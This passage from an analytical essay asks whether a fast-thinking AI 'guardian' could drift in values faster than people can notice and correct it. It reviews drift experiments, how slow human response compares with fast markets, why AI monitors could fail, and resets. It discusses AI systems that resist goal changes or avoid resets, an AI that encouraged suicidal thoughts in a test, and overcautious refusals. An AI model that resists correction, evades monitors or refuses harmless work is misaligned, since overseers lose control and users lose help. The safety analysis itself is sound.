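| LLaMA-3.1-70B | no | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |

Reminders lowered the level for the smaller model but slightly raised it for the larger one, so *Drift No More?* overstates the result when it claims that they consistently lower it. But in the tests with simulated passengers and shoppers, reminders cut the average divergence of all three models by 6 to 12 per cent.

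A negative slope is weaker evidence of a pull than it seems. If the divergence at each turn were random and independent of the turn before, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the slope would be about −1 without any pull. The slopes for LLaMA-3.1-70B are close to this. The slope of −2.44 is odd for a different reason. Taken literally, it means that at every turn the divergence overshoots 17.6 by 1.44 times its previous distance from that level, so the swings would keep growing and it would never settle there. The line was fitted to only seven changes, from eight turns, which may explain the strange value.

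In the experiments, divergence did not build up over about ten turns. This is evidence against a steep, steady trend, but it is little help in judging whether anything would bring back a model that had drifted far.

### What takes a chatbot out of character

If each turn is close to a fresh draw, a chatbot's behaviour should depend more on what someone has just said to it than on how it behaved before. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found evidence of this inside the models. They had three open models play hundreds of roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers that pass through a network while it writes. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's usual character, the helpful assistant. This gave them a direction along which they could place any reply, with the assistant at one end and characters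 such as ghosts and bards at the other.

The researchers next had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when users wanted help with programming or writing. They moved away from it when users confided emotional troubles or discussed the nature of AI, and especially when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings.

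The content of the latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on its previous position, although the message usually depends on the earlier conversation. A chatbot that has adopted a mystical persona may therefore return to its assistant persona as soon as a user gives it an ordinary task, such as checking a spreadsheet.

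A model can do harm when it leaves the assistant's character. In one test conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved further and further from that character and eventually encouraged thoughts of suicide. Across many roles, models that had moved further away were more likely to answer a harmful request. But distance alone is a poor guide to values. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often.

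The importance of the latest message is only partly reassuring for a guardian. A person talking to a chatbot can change the subject, but a guardian reflecting alone writes its own latest message, so each thought shapes the next. The closest present equivalent is a model talking to itself.

### Models talking to themselves

When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other freely, the conversations repeatedly followed the same course, which the company described in 2025 in the model's system card, a report on its testing. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90 per cent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then broke down into symbols. Anthropic called the result a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Perhaps each copy returns its partner's warmth slightly more strongly, so that a small bias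 grows with every exchange.

Other companies' models can also end up in the blissful state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let two copies of the same model discuss whatever they liked for 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the state within the first half of the conversation and stayed in it. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. So the outcome depends on the model as well as the situation.

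Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one copy in favour and the other against. They turned every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, so they could plot each debate as a path. The paths began close together and then separated, and each model tended to finish in its own region. When a few models repeated the debates with a different random start, they finished in much the same region as before. The pattern also held when neither copy had to defend a side.

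The plots and repeated runs are better evidence of separate regions than the score that Ko and Geiping calculate. They divide the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, and take a result above one as a sign of separation. But the distances between two sets of scattered points include the scatter of both sets, so the score would exceed one even if two models finished in exactly the same region. Two completely overlapping regions of equal spread would score two, and about half of the models scored below that.

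When a model settles somewhere, it might be the topic, the style or the values that have settled. Ko and Geiping could largely rule out the topic, because they subtracted the average of all replies on the same topic before comparing models. Style was a big part of what remained. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 was the most argumentative and the least inclined to agree.

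The researchers measured opinions separately, by asking each model after every turn how far it supported the proposition. When two copies of a model talked without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a level typical of that model rather than growing more extreme. In debates between different models, Grok's replies came to resemble its opponent's, but its stated opinion remained different. Models can therefore share a style and still disagree, and two conversations that read very differently may express the same view.

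Lopez-Sola and colleagues found changes that look more like changes in values. After long conversations with copies of themselves, models answered questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's worldviews. They described nature as conscious, and treated truth and morality as relative, more often than they had before the conversations. The change in views about consciousness would matter a great deal in a guardian, because it might extend its protection to whatever it had come to regard as conscious.

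However, the models still had the conversation in their context when they answered, so they may have been staying consistent with what they had just written. Since the conversation did not change the models themselves, a fresh copy without it would answer as before.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the models dangerous requests, such as questions about hazardous chemicals. After the conversations, every model with room for improvement answered more of these requests safely, and the blissful models improved most. The researchers are careful not to credit bliss itself. Most of the blissful conversations came from different models than the others did, and a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash harder to misuse. Grok 4.3 became overcautious and refused about six times as many harmless requests.

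Models also influence each other. When two different models debated in Ko and Geiping's experiment, their end points were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each had debated itself. Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way towards its partners' usual end points, but GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds. This is a risk for makers who plan to have other AI systems watch a guardian, because watchers that talk to it regularly might gradually come to sound like it, and perhaps to agree with it.

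### Agents that remember and rewrite themselves

Most of these experiments left the models with no lasting memory. The experiments in which something lasted are more relevant to a guardian, but they are newer.

Stored memories can distort an agent's decisions even if nobody alters the agent itself. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the choices agents make in using outside software when they have no memories, neutral memories or biased memories. The neutral memories serve as a control, because having any memories at all might make an agent worse. Biased memories led to worse choices than neutral ones in every model tested, even when they made up only a small part of what the agent recalled.

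An agent's memory can become biased even if nobody plants false information in it. Agents often summarise old notes to save space. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) explains how each summary can lose a little of the original meaning. A note that someone prefers not to fly at night might become "avoids night flights" and later "won't fly". Each new summary starts from the latest version, so the error remains unless the agent checks the original. The paper suggests that such biases could eventually shift an agent's behaviour away from its instructions, but it only illustrates the process and does not measure its speed.

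Agents that learn from their own successes can also become less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) offers several hypotheses about why. Safety training may be shallow enough to wear off, and agents may rely too much on their own past experience. Each round of learning may also strengthen an agent's focus on finishing the task, until it neglects the limits on how to do so. None of these causes requires an attacker. *SEABench* (2026) sets out a test, also without an attacker, that compares the same agent before and after a number of updates. One danger it looks for is that an agent will turn a useful shortcut from one task into an unsafe general rule.

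A guardian that could rewrite its own instructions would have another way to change. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 runs in which six models repeatedly revised their own prompts. Whether a model eventually stopped making changes depended mainly on which model it was. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most of each model's runs. They were present from the first version and in some cases survived more than a hundred revisions. No model adopted deception or harm as a value.

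This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that a guardian would protect its own values. But the study recorded what the prompts said, not how the models then behaved. GPT-4o also kept revising for over a hundred rounds, yet an independent judge could not tell its new versions from the old ones, so the longest runs may contain less change than their length would imply. Rewording "be honest" a hundred times is a poor test of honesty, and the guardian with the archive would pass it too.

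*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) examines the same process in ordinary writing. When a model repeatedly revises a text, the wording tends to settle into a range the model favours, and the changes become smaller. A prompt may therefore stop changing only because its wording has reached that range.

Very few published runs last long, even in calendar time. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a 23-day run of one agent with lasting memory, which operated on 19 of those days. The agent carried work over between sessions, diagnosed some of its own faults, and kept detailed logs so that people could reconstruct its decisions. The developers call their evidence limited, and with only one agent and no comparison, readers can't tell how much of its behaviour came from its memory.

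### What the runs leave open

These studies seem to favour different drift models, often depending on whether the system keeps a record or memory. Within a single conversation, behaviour tends to level off, which fits mean reversion, or values that never moved and only looked noisy. The conversations between copies and the coding experiments also suggest a pull, but towards a model's own habits or trained values, which may not be what its makers intended. Once drift has entered a record or memory, however, many systems continue from wherever it has taken them, as in a random walk or a steady trend. A guardian would have a memory, so this last group of results should count for more, although it has the least evidence behind it.

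Almost none of the experiments changed the models' weights. When training continues, values can shift quickly, as they did in the small Llama model that Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned. A guardian that kept learning while it worked might change in ways that no experiment with fixed weights could reveal.

Continued learning would also make test results go out of date. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with a memory is no longer quite the system that testers examined a week earlier, even if nobody has announced a change. At k = 1,000, the agent would do 19 years of thinking in that week.

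The trading and coding experiments measured what models did as well as what they wrote. But the goals came from a prompt, and giving up a goal set by a short instruction is very different from giving up a value that shapes everything an agent does. Arike and colleagues recommend that others study goals acquired in training.

The runs are also very short. At the human rate for clipped thought, 100,000 tokens are a little over three hours of thinking, and even that is an overestimate, because the models read much of the text rather than wrote it. A thousand years would take about 265 billion tokens. Runs this short can't show whether a small trend would continue for centuries, or whether a pull that holds for ten turns would still hold after a million.

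For the same reason, the runs can't rule out rare switches. Even if all 240 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs had been as long as the longest, they would add up to only about a month of thinking. With no switches in a month, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that a switch happens less than once in about eleven subjective days, which pass in 16 minutes at k = 1,000.

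## How slowly humans notice and respond

The argument's fourth premise is that people notice changes in the guardian and respond to them on calendar time. The response lag, L, has four parts. Somebody first has to notice that the guardian is different. People then have to understand the change, decide what to do about it, and do it:

L = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting.

Suppose the guardian starts moving repair crews from hospitals to its archive of brain scans, and an auditor notices after six weeks. Her colleagues need two months to work out that the guardian now counts the scans as people. A committee takes another two months to decide on a correction, and engineers take two weeks to make it. Noticing and correcting the change takes about six months in total.

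Meanwhile, the guardian thinks for k × L subjective years. At k = 50, it does about 15 months of thinking in nine days. At k = 100, it does 300 years of thinking while a parliament spends three years on a law. The correction may also be out of date when it arrives. At k = 1,000, the guardian would have thought for about 370 years since the auditor's discovery, and it might have drawn many further conclusions from its view of stored copies, which would remain after that view was corrected.

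Speed does help the auditor in one way, because a fast drift becomes visible sooner. If she can see a change only once it reaches size D, and the later stages take M years, then

drift when the response takes effect = D + r × k × M,

where r is again the drift per subjective year. Suppose r is 0.01 points, as in the earlier example of a steady trend, D is 2 points and M is the four and a half months that her colleagues needed. At human speed, the drift takes 200 years to become visible and then hardly grows before people correct it. At k = 1,000, it becomes visible after 73 days and reaches 5.7 points, which is still below the 10 points at which the makers wanted to step in. At k = 10,000, it becomes visible within about a week but reaches 39 points. For a very fast guardian, understanding, deciding and acting therefore matter more than noticing.

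### Why slow controllers lose control

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, argued that people can control a machine only if their understanding of it keeps pace with its performance. He was responding to a common assumption that humans could always intervene in a machine's operation because they had made it. Wiener replied that people might eventually understand any machine, but perhaps not until it had finished what it was doing, like a driver who reacts to a wall only after hitting it.

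His example was a program that learned to play checkers by adjusting how much weight it gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. This shows how quickly a machine can get beyond its maker's understanding, but it is little evidence about values, because the program's goal was always to win at checkers.

Wiener also saw that an off switch is of little use to people who don't know when to press it. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but can't stand because they can't sense their body's position. In another example, a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible fills its warehouse with bottles nobody wants. The owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

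Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic gap" for a difference in speed between a computation and whatever controls it. He suggests such a gap may have contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, because regulators did not understand how financial instruments were changing. He also describes an "ethical gap", in which computation runs too fast for people to work out what goals it should have.

In control theory, a delay has the same effect as looking at a system only occasionally, because the controller acts on old information. Someone steering a boat that responds slowly will turn too far one way and then too far the other. Sandberg points out that a controller can also lose its target if the target moves too fast, and that the system may then suddenly become worse than useless.

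A simple equation shows when this could happen to the guardian's makers. Let x be the drift, and suppose it feeds on itself at a rate of a per calendar year. The makers push back with strength g, in proportion to the drift as it was L years ago:

x′(t) = a x(t) − g x(t − L),

where x′(t) is the rate at which the drift is changing. If a × L is less than 1, the makers can choose a g that brings the drift back to zero. If it is more than 1, no g will work. A weak correction can't overcome the drift, and a strong one overshoots because it responds to old information, so the guardian's values swing back and forth by larger and larger amounts.

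If the drift doubled every 100 subjective years, the makers of a guardian at k = 100 could keep control with a lag of up to 1.4 years. At k = 1,000, their lag would have to be less than 53 days. They could tolerate a longer lag if they could predict the drift and correct it in advance, but that would require understanding the guardian very well. A drift that didn't compound would be easier to control.

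### Picturing the difference in speed

In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how he helps people imagine how slow humans could seem to a fast AI. He shows them slow-motion footage in which people hardly seem to move while a train comes to a stop, then asks them to imagine AI systems that act ten million times faster than humans for a year. To such a system, one second of our time would last nearly four months.

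The film itself is far less extreme. A commenter estimated from its frame rate that it was slowed down only about 26 times. The fastest mode of GPT-5.6 Sol already outpaces clipped thought by more than three times that factor.

Other commenters objected that physical action doesn't speed up with thought. One pointed out that moving a drone 100 times as fast would take at least 10,000 times the energy. This objection matters for how quickly an AI could seize power, but it doesn't slow down drift, because a guardian can change its values without moving anything. The limit on physical action does give people some time between the drift and its consequences. If the guardian needed a year to build a fortress around its archive, its makers would have that year to notice the construction, although by then the change in its values might be complete.

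*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional AI company whose systems speed up its research. One of them, Agent-2, never finishes learning, because the company updates it each day with data that the previous day's version generated. If people took nine days to investigate a change, the version they were studying would be nine updates out of date by the time they finished.

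Agent-2 triples the pace of the company's work on better algorithms. That figure includes the time that experiments take, so it isn't a value of k, and the system's thinking might have to speed up much more than threefold to achieve it. At a hundredfold pace, the company would make five to ten years of ordinary progress in about 18 to 37 days, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect diminishing returns to slow it after that. These numbers are part of a scenario, and its authors thought that progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they described. Like Critch's film, the scenario illustrates the fourth premise but is not evidence for it.

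### Why people can't simply decide faster

People could shorten L by deciding faster, but their decisions might get worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines twentieth-century history running ten times as fast while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that he and the others involved would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

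According to the paper, if technology changes ten times as fast and people don't, it is as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. By the same calculation, the makers of a guardian at k = 1,000 would in effect be awake for one minute a day.

Institutions add further delays, even in emergencies. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this may have been partly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. At k = 1,000, those 15 days would be 41 subjective years. The notice period lets people outside the agency prepare, so removing it would save time but leave fewer people able to catch a mistake.

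Countries with nuclear weapons face much shorter deadlines. According to Sandberg, a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough time for a phone call, and only about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. Governments can act that quickly only if they have decided in advance what to do. A guardian's makers could also plan ahead, which would shorten the deciding and acting stages. But the guardian might change in a way that none of them had considered, and they would have no plan for that.

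### What happened in fast markets

Financial markets provide the best measurements of how people cope with machines that act faster than they do. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, prices on American markets plunged within minutes. A fund manager had decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the selling algorithm set its rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster as others traded more.

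According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m. At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices stabilised. The safeguard worked before anyone understood the problem, but it didn't remove the cause, and the algorithm kept selling until 2.51.

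In *What Caused Flash Crash*, the journalist Kevin Drum (2010) found the explanation for the flash crash worrying because nobody had manipulated the market. Regulators can at least try to monitor manipulation, he pointed out, but a large sale breaks no rule. Drift in a guardian's values could be similarly hard to watch for, since each step might be a reasonable thought.

People needed much longer to understand the crash than the safeguard needed to stop it. According to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, two American regulators published a preliminary report 12 days after the crash and the full report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), after nearly five months. The regulators might have worked faster if prices had still been falling. But they had records of the trades and were studying a crash that had ended, whereas a guardian would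 keep changing while people studied it.

The table shows how much thinking a guardian would do during responses of different lengths.

| Response | Calendar time | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause in E-Mini trading | 5 seconds | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Nine-day investigation | 9 days | 15 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Notice of an FDA meeting | 15 days | 2 years | 4 years | 41 years |
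| Full report on the Flash Crash | 147 days | 20 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| New law | 3 years | 150 years | 300 years | 3,000 years |

Many smaller crashes are over before a person could notice them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for runs of at least ten consecutive moves in the same direction that changed the price by more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, including a crash that lasted 25 milliseconds. By comparison, a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

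The researchers also found that the sizes of events lasting more than one second fitted a power law, a common pattern in financial markets in which movements become rarer in a regular way as they get larger. The pattern broke down when they included shorter events, which were too brief for people to react to. They concluded that machines alone set prices at these speeds, and that people and machines set them together over longer periods. A second paper by the group, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), argues that speeding up a system can therefore create new kinds of behaviour as people lose the ability to intervene.

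Later research casts doubt on the idea that machines cause these events by reacting to each other. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the crashes. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events among 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 among 100 in 2021. The gap between buying and selling prices typically widened beforehand, which suggests the market had too few offers to absorb a large order. A human trader could also cause such an event by placing a large order at the wrong moment.

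The cause matters for preventing these events, but it makes little difference to the fourth premise. Whether a person or a machine starts a crash, nobody can intervene if it is over in 25 milliseconds. The damage can also last. Braun and colleagues followed prices for 100 trades after each event, and prices recovered completely in fewer than 40 per cent of cases.

### What automatic safeguards miss

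The five-second pause in 2010 was a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops trading when a preset condition is met. Such rules let people decide in advance and let a machine act at its own speed. However, the pause applied only to the E-Mini, and FOW reports that a second liquidity crisis (a shortage of willing buyers and sellers) began at about the same time.

Sandberg explains that how well a circuit breaker works depends on its trigger. A trigger that can occur when nothing is wrong causes false alarms, and one that can miss real problems may leave people feeling safe when they are not. Even a sensible measure, such as trading volume, can miss subtle changes in how prices move together that warn of a wider collapse.

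The makers of a guardian could set a circuit breaker to stop it if it rewrote its instructions or caused a death. Neither trigger would stop the guardian with the archive, because the wording of its instructions stays the same and it could reinforce the archive for years before anybody died as a result. A trigger for spending on the archive would stop it, but the makers would have to think of that trigger before the guardian began to see stored copies as people.

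### Why drift is harder to notice than a crash

Anyone can look up a market price, so a crash is obvious within minutes. There is no comparable number for a guardian's values, so people would have to infer them from what the guardian says and does.

The guardian's behaviour may not change until long after its values do. As long as it has enough repair crews for both the archive and the hospitals, it will behave much the same whether it sees the stored copies as backups or as people. The difference might first show when a flood threatens both the archive and a town, and the guardian can save only one.

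Faster thinking doesn't make such a flood arrive sooner. If one happens every two years on average, the makers may wait about two years for it, which is 2,000 subjective years at k = 1,000. So the earlier point that people notice a fast drift sooner applies only if the drift shows in everyday behaviour, and this one might not.

The makers could instead ask the guardian what it would do in a flood, but that would work only if it answered honestly and someone thought to ask about the archive.

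People's own standards also change. Children who grow up visiting stored copies of their grandparents may come to think of the copies as family. If the guardian's values have moved 10 points and the public's have moved 8 in the same direction, the guardian will seem to people to have moved only 2. The makers' grandchildren might see no drift. They might be right to agree with the guardian, but they would no longer be checking it against the values its makers gave it.

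A slower guardian gives people more time to respond, but their standards for judging it are also more likely to change in that time. Few people change their view of what a person is within six months, so the makers of a guardian at k = 1,000 would judge five centuries of its thinking by almost the same standards as before. At k = 10, the same amount of thinking would take 50 years, and many of the people judging it would have grown up under the guardian's protection.

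Wiener noticed that a mismatch in speed causes trouble whichever side is faster. He gave the example of scientists, who each see only a small part of a process in which fifty years are like a day in a person's life. An official who watched a slow guardian for her whole career would have a similar problem, because the change she saw might be too small to worry her.

### Fast AI monitors

One reply to the fourth premise is that other AI systems, which could think as fast as the guardian, could watch it on people's behalf. Organisations already handle fast problems this way. Sandberg notes that they tend to have quick subsystems at lower levels, because a problem that develops faster than the leadership can notice, understand and react to it will probably defeat the organisation. Japan's earthquake warning system, for example, stops trains before the shaking reaches them.

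A monitor at k = 1,000 could read a day of the guardian's thinking in about a minute and a half. Within minutes, it might flag the first argument that stored copies are people, long before anyone moved a repair crew.

However, the monitor would mainly shorten the first stage of the response. In the auditor's case, noticing took six weeks out of six months, so even instant detection would have left four and a half months for the other stages. Monitors could also help people understand what had changed, but they would save much more time if they could pause the guardian as soon as they raised an alarm. People could then take months to decide without its values changing further. Its makers would have to trust the monitors to pause it at the right time, and they would have to accept that nobody would be guarding humanity during the pause.

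A simple monitor that looks for forbidden words or actions has no values that could drift, but it is another circuit breaker and catches only what its designers expected. To recognise a new kind of drift, a monitor would have to understand the guardian's arguments and judge what they implied for people. That sort of reflection might change the monitor's values, just as it might change the guardian's.

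If the two drifted in different directions, the monitor would still be useful, because it would see that the guardian's values had moved away from its own. If they drifted together, it might see nothing. The random-walk model from earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose the guardian's values and the monitor's each typically move σ√s after s subjective years, and ρ is the correlation between their movements. The typical gap between them is then

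σ × √(2s(1 − ρ)).

With σ = 0.1, ten years at k = 1,000 would typically move the guardian's values by 10 points. If the monitor drifted independently (ρ = 0), the typical gap between them would be 14 points. At ρ = 0.9 it would be 4.5 points, and at ρ = 0.99 only 1.4. A steady trend that affected both equally would leave no gap.

Nobody has measured ρ for a guardian and its monitor. It could be high if the same company trained both on similar data, or if both were exposed to the same persuasive arguments. More monitors of the same kind wouldn't help much, because they would drift the same way.

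The market model of Johnson and colleagues contains a similar effect. When traders far outnumber strategies, they unintentionally crowd into the same ones, and price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, N. With plenty of strategies, the swings grow only in proportion to √N, so for 100 traders the factor is 10 instead of 100. Adding traders who do the opposite of the crowd makes the swings in the model much smaller. The later research gives reasons to doubt that crowding explains real crashes, but the mathematics still supports using monitors that differ from each other and from the guardian.

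Another answer to the objection is to use monitors that can't build up centuries of reflection. The makers could restart a monitor from a saved copy every day, with no memory of the day before. It would compare the guardian with its own original values, so it would see the whole drift, however gradual. This is probably the best form of the reply, because the monitor could read quickly without reflecting for long. But a fresh monitor might not be able to follow an argument that the guardian had developed over five hundred years, or might be convinced by it after one reading. If it did raise an alarm, it could report only that the guardian had changed, and people would still have to decide whether the change was an improvement.

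Monitors that keep their memories face a further problem, because talking to people is slow. Sandberg expects fast systems to have reasons to deal mostly with each other, since the slowest participant in a conversation sets its pace. At k = 1,000, a monitor that waited an hour for a person to answer a question would wait six weeks of its own time. The guardian could answer the same question almost at once. Ko and Geiping's debates suggest that models can grow more alike by talking to each other. So a monitor that spent centuries of subjective time talking with the guardian, and heard from a person only every few weeks, could easily come to share the guardian's view of the archive.

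## Ways to bound drift in a fast guardian

Since monitors might come to share a guardian's drifting values, its makers would also want to limit the drift itself. In the simplest case, drift before anyone responds is r × k × L, and most proposals address one part of this formula. A guardian that protected its own goals would have a low r. Resets and short-lived copies would keep changes from adding up, speed limits would lower k, and pauses would make the guardian wait while people responded.

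### Letting the guardian protect its own goals

A chess-playing robot would refuse an upgrade that made it prefer draughts if it judged the upgrade by how much good chess would follow. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals in this way unless their designers acted to prevent it.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals from changing, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. He calls this goal-content integrity. The argument covers only final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, so the agent can still change its methods.

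Goal-content integrity, an agent's tendency to preserve its own goals, casts doubt on the premise that thinking can change the guardian's values. Speed might even strengthen this tendency. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expected systems to deliberate carefully before rewriting themselves, because a small error in their goals would spoil everything they did afterwards. At k = 1,000, a guardian could spend a subjective year checking each change to its code and still make the change within nine hours.

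Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions to the expectation that agents will preserve their goals. An agent might give itself a real desire for revenge to deter enemies who could see it. Omohundro treats this as an odd case, but deterring attackers is part of a guardian's job, and a guardian that made itself vengeful might stay vengeful after the attacker was gone. A guardian might also delete parts of its goals that take up a lot of storage and seem unlikely to matter, such as a rule for an emergency that has never happened. Bostrom adds that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate, so a guardian told to grow wiser would have a reason to change.

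The guardian with the archive kept the wording of its goal and changed only its understanding of it, and goal-content integrity does little to prevent this. Omohundro's argument shows how it could happen. He expects an AI's first goals to be implicit in an algorithm, and he expects the AI to make them explicit so that later versions of itself can serve them. To make "protect people" explicit, a guardian has to decide who counts as people. If it decides wrongly, it will preserve the wrong definition.

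He also expects advanced systems to remove inconsistencies from their preferences, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles and never be better off. The guardian with the archive noticed that it protected patients under anaesthetic but not stored copies, and it may have seen this as the same kind of flaw. It removed the inconsistency by extending its protection to the archive. So the pressure towards consistency that leads an agent to state its goals clearly can also lead it to change whom those goals cover.

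New knowledge can force a similar choice. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions that an agent may have to restate its goals when its basic picture of the world changes. Before anyone could scan a brain, everyone the guardian protected had both a living body and a mind, so "protect living bodies" and "protect minds" would have required the same actions. Once the archive exists, the two instructions conflict, and nothing in the guardian's past behaviour shows which one its makers meant.

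Bostrom thinks people often seem happy to let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. They see themselves as learning what they really care about. A guardian could honestly describe its new view of the archive the same way, and its makers would have trouble showing it was wrong.

Goal protection also makes drift harder to correct. *The Basic AI Drives* describes systems that resist changes to their goals, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that they would have reason to spread copies of themselves over a wide area, so that losing one would matter less. A guardian that had come to value the archive would resist an update meant to undo that change as firmly as it once resisted attackers. Goal protection is therefore most useful to the makers while the guardian's goals are still right.

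### Stored copies and resets

Makers who don't trust a guardian to protect its own values could keep a copy of the original. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, would make it possible to preserve complex values for millions of years or longer. An institution run by such systems could store its values digitally, correct errors in the files and keep copies in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action would then be likely to interrupt the institution.

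Error correction is the easy part. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping every day, a deliberately pessimistic figure. If the makers keep several copies, they can compare them daily and set each bit to the majority value. This fails only if most of the copies flip the same bit on the same day. With five copies and a chance p of flipping, the daily probability of failure is about 10p<sup>3</sup> for each bit. The table shows the result for a guardian whose parameters fill a trillion bytes, assuming the copies fail independently.

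| Copies | Chance of a wrong bit per day | Errors in the whole guardian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 8 million a day |
| 3 | 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 24 a day |
| 5 | 10<sup>−17</sup> | one in 34 years |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup> | one in 10 million years |

These figures apply to a file in storage. A running guardian changes because it learns and reflects. Error correction can't separate sound changes in the guardian's beliefs from mistaken ones, so it would copy both.

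Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore also suggest consulting earlier versions. If the guardian wants to move repair crews from the hospitals to the archive, its makers can start the original version, describe the situation and ask what it would do. They could also replace the running guardian with the original at regular intervals, so that little change could build up however fast it thought. The premise that change grows with all the thinking a guardian has done would then no longer hold, because only the thinking since the last reset would count.

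If a guardian at k = 1,000 were reset every day, it would never accumulate more than 2.7 subjective years of thinking. Under the steady trend from earlier, its values would move by about 0.03 points before each reset, compared with 100 points over ten years without resets. Under the random walk, they would typically move by less than 0.2 points before each reset.

Resets are less effective against rare switches. If a switch is equally likely in every subjective year, averaging one per 10,000, the chance of at least one within ten calendar years is still 63 per cent. A reset would undo each switch in less than a day, but a powerful guardian might need only a few hours to disable the resets. Resets would prevent a switch that depends on a chain of argument lasting subjective centuries, because the guardian would never reach the end of it.

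Resetting the guardian also makes it forget what it has learned. Someone who tried to break into a laboratory on Monday could try again on Tuesday, after a reset, knowing how the guardian had responded, while the guardian would not remember the first attempt. Its makers would want it to keep what it had learned about attackers and lose only the changes in its values. This is hard in present language models because the same parameters hold both knowledge and values. Even if they could be separated, the facts the guardian kept could change its values again. For example, a guardian that remembered waking a few copies and hearing them grieve might return to its new view of the archive within an hour of each reset.

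Old versions also make poor judges of new situations. Suppose the makers saved the original before anyone had run an emulated brain, and now ask it whether to evacuate a city of emulations before a flood. It would need a long briefing, and whoever wrote it could strongly influence the answer. If the present guardian wrote the briefing, the check would no longer be independent. The makers could write it themselves, but the present guardian would keep thinking while they did.

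The original may also have been wrong from the start. The 1972 guardian that enforced a ban on interracial marriage would enforce it again after every reset, and with seven stored copies it could do so for longer than humans have existed. The "lock-in" in the title of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's paper refers to this danger, since lock-in preserves bad values as well as good ones. The makers could update the saved version when they changed their minds, but they would have to judge whether each change was an improvement.

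Finally, the guardian might not accept the resets. On its first day, goal-content integrity gives it a good reason to agree to daily resets, because they protect its current goals. If its goals changed, it would have the same kind of reason to avoid the next reset. Frequent resets are safer for this reason too, since they give the guardian less time to change its mind about them.

### Many short lives in place of one long one

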